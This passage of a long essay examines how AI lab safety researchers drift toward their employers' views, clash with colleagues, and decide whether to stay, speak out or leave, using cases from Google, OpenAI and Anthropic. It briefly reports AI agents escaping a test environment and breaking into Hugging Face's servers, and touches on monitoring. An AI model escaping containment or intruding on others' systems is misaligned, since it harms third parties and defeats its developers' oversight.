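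Equity can bias a researcher, but it can also fund donations, support a family or give her enough savings to resign. Those savings might make her more independent once she has sold the shares. Declining equity would also achieve less if she has no say in releases than if the lab needs her signature.

### What researchers can say, and what they come to believe

A lab's confidentiality rules can affect a researcher's judgement as well as her public statements. If she can't describe an unreleased model to friends outside the lab, only her colleagues can tell her that she has misread the evidence about it. They have probably heard the same internal arguments and may share her blind spots.

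What people say can also change what they believe. Moore and colleagues discuss two explanations. The first is that people more easily recall arguments they have already made, so someone who has spent an afternoon listing a lab's strengths will find its weaknesses harder to recall. The second is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of noticing that one's conduct contradicts one's beliefs. People can't undo what they have done, so the easiest way to relieve the discomfort is to change their beliefs.

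For example, a researcher may agree not to publicly criticize a release she opposes. At first she knows that she is keeping quiet because of her contract. After the fourth such release, she has to see herself as someone who either kept quiet about four dangerous releases or overestimated the danger. The second view is easy to accept because it is more comfortable and might be true.

Some critics believe that this silence extends beyond the labs, because people who hope to work at a lab, cooperate with one or keep friends who work there may also avoid criticising it. These critics think that losing this criticism does more harm than safety staff do good from inside, because public pressure and regulation are more likely than research to make AI safe.

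One defender of lab jobs agreed that there could be such an effect but thought it was a bigger problem for people who want careers in AI policy. Working at a lab can also help researchers' warnings reach more people. The same person doubted that a Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have attracted as much attention if an unaffiliated group had written it. In their view, the risk of co-option means that some people, but not everyone, should stay outside the labs. That conclusion is reasonable if the remaining outsiders are numerous and prominent enough to be heard.

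### Drift towards what the product needs

A researcher's work can shift towards her lab's commercial needs without anyone ordering the change. Suppose she can spend either 18 months studying whether models might conceal their goals or two months building a filter that stops a model from explaining how to make explosives. The product team needs the filter. If she builds it, she gets computing power quickly, her colleagues thank her, her manager has something to put in her review, and someone then asks her for another filter.

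After three of these projects she knows more about filters than anyone else at the lab, and people tend to think that whatever they have spent years on is important. She may now believe that filters are a central problem in AI safety. She came to the lab to study something else and never decided to give it up, though each decision she made was defensible and the filters may well have prevented harm.

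Safety work can also end up serving the product without changing its subject. If a test measures dangerous abilities that also make a model more useful, engineers can train the next model to score higher on it. Ellen adds that research into what a model could do wrong may give colleagues ideas for new capabilities.

Managers can also reassign people. Ellen points out that staff who are told to do work they never signed up for can either comply or lose their jobs. He had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours preparing the Gemini model for launch. He said that he couldn't confirm this and asked anyone who knew DeepMind's researchers to check.

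Gradual drift in a researcher's judgement is harder to identify than an order to change direction, because good researchers often change direction for good reasons. A researcher may learn from practical work that her original question was badly posed. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team is ambiguous in this way. The company's leaders saw their preference for testing current models as a better approach to safety, while a critic saw it as a move towards whatever helped the next launch.

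### Whether influence runs only from lab to researcher

In online debates, some critics of the labs claim that they inevitably corrupt their safety staff. On this view, anyone who joins in order to influence a lab will find that all the influence goes the other way, and those already there should resign. The argument has roughly these premises:

1. Money, prestige and colleagues change people's beliefs more than they expect.
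2. One person can't change a company with a thousand staff, investors to satisfy and rivals to beat.
3. A researcher who thinks she will be an exception is already showing the effects of the first premise.

There is decent evidence for the first premise. The studies of Chatman's auditors and of the agents in the mock sale suggest that belonging to a group affects people's values and judgement, and that people underestimate the effect. But this is evidence of a tendency, and it falls well short of showing that labs corrupt everyone. Someone can also be biased about her employer and still be right about it most of the time.

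The second premise is stronger for a lone newcomer than for a group. Suppose that 1,000 people at a lab rate the danger of AI from 1 to 7. A new researcher rates it at 7 and everyone else at 3, so the average is 3.004. If each person moves halfway to the average over a year, she drops to about 5, while each of her colleagues rises by only 0.002. Their increases add up to exactly as much as her fall, so in total she has influenced the lab as much as it has influenced her, but no one would notice any difference in the lab.

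If 50 people start at 7, the average is 3.2. After a year, each of them has dropped by 1.9 points and each of the other 950 has risen by 0.1. The 50 have shifted the lab slightly but lost a good deal of their own conviction.

This model unrealistically treats everyone as equally persuasive. A researcher whom the chief executive trusts may have more influence than a hundred others, and a chief executive who cares only about growth may outweigh the whole safety team. The model also assumes that people are swayed only by how many others hold a view, but a good experiment might persuade them more than the opinion of the person who ran it.

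Someone replying to Ellen argued that influence on shared beliefs is the main reason to join. Beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a lab where some people keep arguing persuasively that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. The same person thought that engineers outside the safety team might be especially effective at this, because colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's worry as part of her job. Ellen's critics and the labs' critics could both be right, since a lab might come to believe that its models are dangerous and still keep building them because its rivals keep building theirs.

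Some cases of influence count against the second premise. OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated, and complaints from some of its researchers preceded changes in its political spending. An older example is the farm interests' influence on the TVA. But the people who changed these organisations could withhold something the organisations needed. A researcher whom the lab could easily replace has no such leverage.

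The third premise is the weakest. It treats a researcher's disagreement as a symptom of co-option, so nothing she says could count against it. It is partly right, because someone's assurance that she is unbiased is poor evidence, but we can look at what she does instead. Leike resigned over OpenAI's priorities, and in September 2026 some Anthropic employees publicly backed a warning from a colleague who had just left, so labs don't silence or persuade everyone. These cases can't show how common co-option is, because researchers who speak out are much easier to see than those who have quietly changed their minds.

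Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that every safety researcher should resign. Many take lab jobs to do research that needs the newest models, and other labs can use a good result even if the researcher's opinions change. The argument is a stronger objection to joining a lab only to change its culture.

### Telling co-option from learning

A researcher who has become less worried since joining a lab can ask herself whether she can name the evidence that changed her mind, and whether the same evidence would have changed it if she had seen it while working somewhere else.

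Suppose Ines put the chance of catastrophe at 20% when she joined her lab and now puts it at 10%. She has probably learned something if she can point to experiments in which monitors caught nearly every attempt at sabotage, and thinks they would have impressed her just as much if she had worked at a nonprofit and had no stake in the result. This is true even if outsiders couldn't have seen the experiments, since access to such evidence is a good reason to work at a lab. But if she can say only that people at the lab are thoughtful and that her old fears seem a little naive, she should be suspicious of her new estimate.

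The size of a change in a researcher's opinion of her lab can also help show whether belonging to it has affected her judgement. Suppose she thought the lab was equally likely to be careful or careless, and then saw it delay a release to fix a fault. If a careful lab is twice as likely to do this as a careless one, the delay should raise her confidence that the lab is careful from 50% to about 67%. If she is now 90% confident, she would need other evidence to justify this, because a rise that large requires evidence nine times as likely from a careful lab as from a careless one. If she can't think of any, belonging to the lab may account for the rest of the rise.

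The test can go wrong if, for example, the evidence she names is sound but incomplete. If a model passes six tests and fails four, and her colleagues talk mostly about the six, she can truthfully list six reasons for confidence. So she should also ask what evidence she would expect if the lab were careless, and whether anyone would have shown it to her.

She may also misjudge how she would react as an outsider. The agents in the experiments had money at stake and still couldn't set their role aside. Someone outside the lab could judge the same evidence more independently, if the lab allowed her to share it.

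The test can also wrongly suggest that a researcher has been co-opted. Experienced people often know things they can't put into words. A researcher may have good reason to trust an engineering team after watching it handle a hundred small problems, but fail the test because she can't fully explain why. Failing doesn't prove that the lab has co-opted her, but it is a reason to look harder for evidence.

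The test also does little to reveal changes in conduct. A researcher who still believes in six weeks of testing has no change of mind to explain, even if she now acts differently. She would learn more by asking herself which decision would make her object openly, and whether she would have given the same answer on the day she joined.

One could estimate how often labs co-opt their staff by using Cable and Parsons' design to survey safety researchers before they apply for jobs and again two years later. It would help to compare those who join labs with those who turn down offers, since everyone's views may shift as AI advances. Even then, a difference between the groups could mean that lab staff had seen better evidence, so the survey would also need a question about what changed their minds.

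## How a safety researcher becomes an adversary of colleagues

A researcher who keeps her own judgement may disagree with her colleagues for years, and at some point they may stop treating her as one of them. The relationship is adversarial when they treat her as an opponent they have to manage, or she treats them that way. Either side can start this, and the other may not notice for months.

### Disagreement, criticism as a job and whistleblowing

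Suppose again that a lab wants to release a model after two weeks of testing and a safety researcher thinks it needs six. If her manager reads her argument and rejects it, they disagree, but if he schedules the release meeting for a day when she is away so that she will miss it, he is treating her as an adversary. She can ask an engineer why he skipped a test without becoming his adversary, but not save his reply in case she can use it against him. A fair test is whether each of them shares information that would help the other's case, as people who merely disagree usually will.

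Some people are paid to criticise. Auditors check whether a company follows its rules, and red teamers attack a model to find out how it could do harm. Engineers expect a red teamer to break things, so they have less reason to see it as disloyalty. But the job title doesn't guarantee that colleagues will listen. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did, and found that resistance and inertia in their organisations made the work less effective. They also point out that red teaming can become a formality, and that companies have a reason not to publish the results, since doing so could hurt their reputation.

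An official critic may be a poor substitute for a sincere one. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that groups came up with more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate.

Whistleblowing and conflict with colleagues can each occur without the other. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli defined whistleblowing in 1985 as disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act on them. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind posted an open letter about confidentiality agreements that they said kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details of what worried them. A researcher can want permission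 to speak and still like her colleagues, though they may not see it that way.

### How goodwill runs out

Adversarial relations often start when one person keeps objecting. In *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), the psychologist Stanley Schachter studied the first meetings of 32 student clubs and secretly placed three helpers in each. The clubs discussed what to do with a young delinquent, on a scale from kindness to punishment, and most members leaned towards kindness. One helper agreed with the majority, another demanded harsh punishment throughout, and the third demanded it at first but let the others persuade him.

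Members addressed far more remarks to the man who held out than to the man who agreed. In clubs that members most liked belonging to, and whose purpose related to the case, remarks to the holdout increased for about half an hour and then declined. Schachter then asked the members whom they would keep if the club had to shrink. They ranked the holdout last, but were about as willing to keep the man who gave in as the one who had agreed all along.

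If a researcher's colleagues stop arguing with her, she could easily think they have accepted her view, when they may have given up on her. This danger is close to co-option, because she can end the pressure at any time by agreeing with them, as the man who gave in did. But Schachter's clubs met for only 45 minutes, and the holdout had no new evidence or useful skill to offer. Colleagues would probably be more patient with a researcher who had found a serious fault in last year's model.

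The psychologist Edwin Hollander explained such patience in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958). He proposed that people build up credit with a group by meeting its expectations and being good at its work, and spend it when they deviate. A member with plenty of credit can break a norm and keep her standing, but she loses her place in the group if her credit runs out.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts with ten points of goodwill, gains two a month by helping colleagues and loses three whenever she objects to a release. If she objects every month, she runs out in ten months. If she objects every other month, she slowly gains goodwill. Real goodwill can't be counted in points, and an objection that delays a launch surely uses up more of it than a minor one. Still, the example shows why two researchers with the same opinions can end up with very different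 amounts of goodwill, depending on how often they object.

Hollander tested part of the idea in 1960, using groups of engineering students that each included a confederate who was nearly always right. The confederate had more influence if he followed the group's procedures at first and broke them later than if he broke them from the start. This suggests a newcomer should wait to raise her first big objection until people know her work.

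Some evidence counts against waiting to object. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues placed two confederates in groups of six and had them call blue slides green. When the two did so every time, the others called the slides green in about 8% of their answers, compared with about 1% when the two were inconsistent. A researcher who lets three releases pass in silence and attacks the fourth may look as if she has no settled view. The effect was small and needed two people, so it supports finding an ally more than objecting to everything alone.

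Once a researcher has lost her colleagues' goodwill, they may also stop telling her things. A manager who expects her to object may leave her off an email thread, perhaps only because he wants the meeting to end on time. She then learns of the decision late and knows less about the reasons for it, so her next objection is more annoying and easier to rebut. She may suspect he is hiding something and start keeping copies of documents. If he finds out, he may think she is preparing to leak them. Both have responded reasonably to what they could see, but neither can easily prove that they meant well. Schachter and Hollander provide evidence for the loss of goodwill but didn't study these later steps, though something similar happened at Google.

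### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a team at Google that studied ethical problems in AI. In 2020, they and others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper about large language models, which Google had begun to use in its search engine. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that such models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training data and produce fluent text that can mislead people.

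That November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its Google authors' names. She asked who had reviewed it and what was wrong with it, and wrote that if Google wouldn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, urging them to stop putting effort into diversity work that she thought Google's leaders ignored. On December 2, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

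Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said that she had resigned. She had offered to leave, though not that day, so Google at least chose the timing. Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that the company's reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of their literature reviews.

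Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021, investigated her, and fired her in February. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because someone who copies files to document mistreatment may still break a reasonable security policy.

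More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest over the dispute. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to question their place at Google. The company promised to change how it handled sensitive departures and reviewed research. Samy Bengio, the manager to whom both women had reported, resigned that April.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

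In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. It was unclear what either had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on the Superalignment team and was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman five months earlier.

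Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview that June, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it sympathetically in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign. He had also written a memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered terrible, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. OpenAI admonished him for this and, in Mowshowitz's words, went on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him.

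OpenAI's main official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he said was normal at OpenAI. He said that when he asked what in it was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. According to Mowshowitz's post, OpenAI also told him that the security memo was the reason he got "a firing and not a warning".

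Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen no denials. OpenAI issued one in July, when a spokeswoman told the New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. The two sides contradict each other about the memo but disagree less about the document, which he admits sharing. He disputes only whether sharing it was wrong.

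If his account is accurate, OpenAI treated him as disloyal for telling its own board about a security problem. He would probably have lost goodwill at any company by bypassing his managers, and he conceded in the interview that he could have been more diplomatic. But a board can't oversee a company if staff may tell it only what their managers want it to hear. His link to Sutskever may also have made OpenAI distrust him, but nothing public shows how much it mattered.

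His dismissal also affected how outsiders interpreted later events. When Sutskever and Leike left in May, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) listed it alongside their departures and two others as raising questions about whether OpenAI's safety team was gradually emptying. These people left for different reasons, but outsiders who don't know the reasons tend to see a pattern.

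### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the trust essential to the company's work (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

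The Wall Street Journal was the first to report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed the Journal's report that OpenAI had accused them of, among other things, passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. Nobody identified the organisation or the material, and the Journal didn't connect the dismissals to the researchers' dealings with the outside evaluator METR.

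Many people were nonetheless thinking about those dealings. In July, OpenAI had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then let METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to study the incident. Korbak was their technical point of contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

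On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article in September about the design of OpenAI's new Astra model, and said they believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning visible to human monitors. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior people supported the work.

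Each also described the reason OpenAI gave them. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak said he was told, verbally and never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed the account for recruiting, had asked IT to remove her access, and had reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He called the firing "pretextual".

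OpenAI rejected this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside auditors, and wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

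Later that month the Journal published more detail. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI began its investigation after the article about Astra. In September, its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on the private messaging app Signal. It suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, partly through disappearing messages. The three deny breaking any rules.

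Disappearing messages would be weak evidence by themselves, because many people use them for privacy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of staff leak secrets, and that 90% of leakers and 30% of everyone else use disappearing messages. Then only about 6% of the people who use them are leakers. But OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct, so it may have had much better evidence.

Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, asked for some of that evidence. He had led its mission alignment team, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that he became the company's "chief futurist" when the team closed. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 relayed his comments in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), which was mainly about David Robinson's resignation days after the dismissals. Achiam didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose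 technical secrets, but he thought it mattered a great deal what kind of information the dismissed researchers had supposedly mishandled, and whether it could justify so serious and potentially damaging a step.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked similar questions on October 29: what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

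The public accounts leave these questions open and don't establish which policies OpenAI had in mind or how clear those policies were at the time. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, so the two sides may sincerely disagree about what was allowed. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to withhold details, such as protecting privacy or the secrets themselves. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether it fired three people for serious breaches, for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, or for something else.

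### What a lab loses when it distrusts safety staff

A lab can have good reasons to be suspicious. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A lab that trusted everyone would eventually lose secrets that could do great harm if misused.

Distrust also reduces reporting, because staff who fear for their jobs report less of what they notice. Suppose two people at a lab could spot a certain fault, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they report 90% of what they notice, there is about a 47% chance that at least one of them reports the fault. If fear reduces that 90% to 40%, the chance falls to about 23%. With ten people in a position to notice, it would fall from about 96% to 72%. Both drops are about 24 percentage points, but the chance of a report falls by roughly half with two people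 and by only a quarter with ten. A lot of safety work is closer to the two-person case, because it concerns faults that only one or two specialists would understand.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They had a stake in this claim, and no survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But the fear could arise even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing them. Employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which of their own habits could get them dismissed, and cautious people may stop talking to outside evaluators even when they are allowed to.

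Staff may also speak up to no effect. According to Constantin, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. After the breach, OpenAI built new monitors and ran them on a replay of the incident, and they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This doesn't prove that listening to the employees would have prevented it, since those monitors didn't exist at the time. The executives may have believed the warning but cared more about the deadline, as nothing suggests that they distrusted the two employees.

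### When opposition has served safety

Some people have made others safer by accepting that their colleagues or the companies they dealt with would see them as opponents. Allan McDonald worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. The night before Challenger's last flight in 1986, he refused to sign the company's recommendation to launch, and a more senior manager signed it instead. After McDonald told the official inquiry what had happened, Thiokol demoted him. When members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters, and the redesigned joints never caused another disaster.

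McDonald's refusal didn't stop the launch. His opposition worked later, because investigators wanted his evidence and Congress could hurt his employer. Frances Kelsey had more power from the start. As a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration, she repeatedly declined to approve thalidomide from 1960 onwards, despite persistent pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Kelsey could block it without the company's consent, and she didn't have to work alongside the people she opposed.

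Most safety researchers at labs have neither Kelsey's authority nor a committee of inquiry ready to hear them. For them, open conflict makes the most sense when colleagues have the facts but won't act on them, and someone outside the lab can act. If colleagues are merely busy or unconvinced, a researcher who treats them as enemies gives up her best chance of persuading them. It is often hard to tell which situation applies, especially for a researcher who has already lost her colleagues' goodwill.

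### Tempered radicals

*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), by the management scholars Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully, describes people who try to avoid both dangers. Tempered radicals are committed to their organisation and also to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. Meyerson and Scully had in mind feminists who taught in business schools, as they did themselves, and others such as Black professionals in mostly white companies. They chose "tempered" partly because tempering toughens steel by heating and cooling it, and partly because such people have tempers and get angry about the gap between their values and their employer's.

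A safety researcher who likes her lab, wants it to do well, and thinks it is moving far too fast would be a "tempered radical", Meyerson and Scully's term for someone committed both to an organization and to a cause at odds with its culture. Her colleagues and her friends outside the lab may both call her a hypocrite and ask why she works there if she thinks the product could kill everyone. Meyerson and Scully wrote that tempered radicals face loneliness, guilt and constant pressure to give up one commitment or the other.

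One way to resist this pressure is to pursue small wins, an idea from the psychologist Karl Weick. Instead of demanding that the lab double its testing time, a researcher might ask to run one extra test on one model. If the test finds something, she can argue for running it again. If the lab refuses, she learns who objects and why. Small wins also use up little goodwill. The danger is that she wins a dozen of them and the lab remains as reckless as before.

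Ren and colleagues describe similar methods among people who work on AI ethics. Some designers practise "soft resistance", which means making values visible, creating room for ethical reflection and gradually changing how their teams work. Others add fairness checks to privacy reviews their companies already require. A safety researcher could likewise add a question about sabotage to an existing security checklist, which engineers may accept more easily than a new form.

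Tempered radicals also learn to speak to each group in its own terms. A researcher might tell the product team that an undetected fault would mean an embarrassing recall, and tell other safety researchers that the same fault could let a model escape its developers' control. Both can be true, but if she talks about recalls for long enough, she may start to think of recalls, rather than loss of control, as the problem.

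Meyerson and Scully were wary of the plan to conform now and push for change after gaining power, though Hollander's theory makes it look sensible because colleagues' tolerance for dissent takes time to earn. Years of conforming can change what a researcher wants, so that by the time she could object safely, she no longer wishes to.

They recommended keeping close ties with people inside and outside the lab. Allies inside make it harder for a researcher to see everyone there as an enemy, and friends outside can tell her when she has begun to repeat the lab's publicity. Labs' confidentiality rules limit what she can tell those friends, and since October 2026 OpenAI's staff have had reason to wonder which conversations with outsiders could get them fired.

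## Staying, speaking out or leaving when values diverge

Small wins help only while a lab keeps granting them. A tempered radical whose lab keeps refusing her requests, or does something she can't accept, has to decide whether to keep arguing internally, speak publicly or resign. Researchers have done all three since 2020, and several responded to the same fear in different ways.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

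In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty, their attachment to the organisation, makes them put off leaving and gives them more reason to speak up. A researcher who thinks her lab has become careless might resign, or she might stay another year and argue for more care because she is fond of the place.

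Managers learn less when people leave than when they speak out. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an essay on Hirschman's theory of exit and voice, explains that departing customers may not make clear what annoyed them, whereas complaints give managers a lot of information.

 

A researcher who says she is resigning to "pursue other opportunities" doesn't tell her managers what to fix. *Models of Man and Models of Policy* points out that speaking out also makes it harder for a firm to quietly shed its most demanding customers.

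When people leave, those who remain can have less influence. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells Hirschman's explanation of why Nigeria's railways did so badly against competition from trucks. Businesses with cargo to ship had quickly switched to trucks, and they were the customers most likely to complain. The government subsidised the railways, so the managers didn't much mind losing the revenue, and few people were left to press them to improve. Similarly, a researcher's resignation may have little effect on a lab with plenty of applicants and investors, while the colleagues who agreed with her lose an ally in later arguments.

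Dissatisfied people may also do nothing, neither speaking out nor leaving. The encyclopedia entry *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* points this out and criticises Hirschman for treating loyalty mostly as a brake on the other two responses. At a lab, a researcher who does nothing could be one who has stopped objecting and is waiting for her shares to vest. Such researchers rarely make the news, so public cases give a poor idea of how common they are.

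Some people leave and speak out at the same time. Hirschman (1994) wrote that hippies withdrew from American society so spectacularly that they came closer to speaking out than the pioneers and immigrants before them. A resignation letter that millions of people read also combines leaving with speaking out.

### What departures do to the people who stay

In "The People Make the Place" (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations attract, hire and keep people who suit them, so their staff become more alike over time. He thought this could eventually endanger an organisation, because people who resemble one another may all miss the same change in the world around them. Chatman's finding that auditors who shared their firm's values stayed longest is some evidence that organisations keep people who suit them.

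Schneider's and Hirschman's accounts of who leaves have different implications for a lab's caution. Suppose seven people at a lab rate the importance of caution from 1 to 7, one at each number, so that the average is 4. If the two people furthest from the average leave, as Schneider's account predicts, the others range from 2 to 6 and the average is still 4. The lab has become more uniform but no less careful. If the two most cautious people leave instead, as Hirschman's example of railway customers suggests, the average falls to 3. For someone worried about AI, which people a lab is losing therefore matters more than whether its staff are becoming more alike.

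### Leaving together to found Anthropic

In late 2020, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues began to leave the company. They founded Anthropic in 2021, and it has presented itself as the more safety-minded lab ever since, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Five of its founders were still there in July 2026, when they all signed a public letter as Anthropic staff.

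Leaving as a group let Anthropic's founders keep their allies, which a researcher who leaves alone can't do. It also let them build the kind of lab they wanted instead of arguing for it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's theory that a lab that built AI carefully and did well commercially would set an example, publish methods for others to copy, and attract talented people its rivals also wanted. The overall risk from AI would then be lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

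A lab that loses a researcher or a candidate may not know why. When a candidate joins his company because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a researcher can influence a lab she never works for by explaining why she turned it down. But the evidence is his own recollection, and he has an obvious interest in believing it.

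The founders' departure changed the industry by creating another leading lab, but it is much less clear whether it reduced the risk. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence over rivals but also speeds up the field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should police themselves at all, and observes that the company now calling for restraint is the one winning the race. Nobody can know what would have happened if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. They might have made it more careful, or spent years losing arguments. They would at least have been there in November 2023, when staff had to choose between Altman and the board.

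### Leaving one at a time in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and quit in April 2024. That August, he said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that roughly 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and that only about 16 remained. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what they could publish. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate about risk was crucial.

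Kokotajlo thought the departures were uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Anthropic's founders, by contrast, had left with a common plan. He also thought the majority's opinions and the staff's incentives shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company, which is close to what Schneider would predict. Kokotajlo's account isn't neutral, and he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

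Many of the people who left went to a lab that suited them better. A copy of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter, lists Jan Leike, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills, Todor Markov and William Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI, as employees of Anthropic. Their departures may have made both labs more uniform, with fewer worried people at OpenAI and more at Anthropic. OpenAI lost their say in its internal debates, though their research was still available to the world.

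Views among OpenAI's staff were still far from uniform two years later. The same copy contains 330 signatures from OpenAI, including the chief scientist's and the head of safety's. This counts against the strongest version of Schneider's theory, in which everyone who disagrees eventually leaves. It counts less against a weaker version, because AI had advanced so much by 2026 that people who hadn't worried before might have started to.

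Kokotajlo's resignation did lead to one clear change in OpenAI's conduct. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put his shares at risk. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI stopped using them and released most former employees from theirs. The complaint was specific, the practice was embarrassing, and OpenAI could end it without delaying any models.

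Kokotajlo's larger complaint was that OpenAI wasn't ready for the AI it was building, and the company's changes in response to that concern are harder to interpret. By August it had set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. It had also publicly opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Kokotajlo supported. He called this a betrayal of a plan from 2022, when people in the industry hoped that laws would be modeled on companies' voluntary commitments.

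### The letter of July 2026

By July 2026 a much larger group was speaking out without leaving. The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The software developer Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

The signatories hoped that speaking together would achieve what none of them could alone. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone had to coordinate. John Schulman, by then at the company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that labs might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. An engineer who thinks she is the only one worried may keep quiet, but she has less reason to after seeing the names of 300 colleagues.

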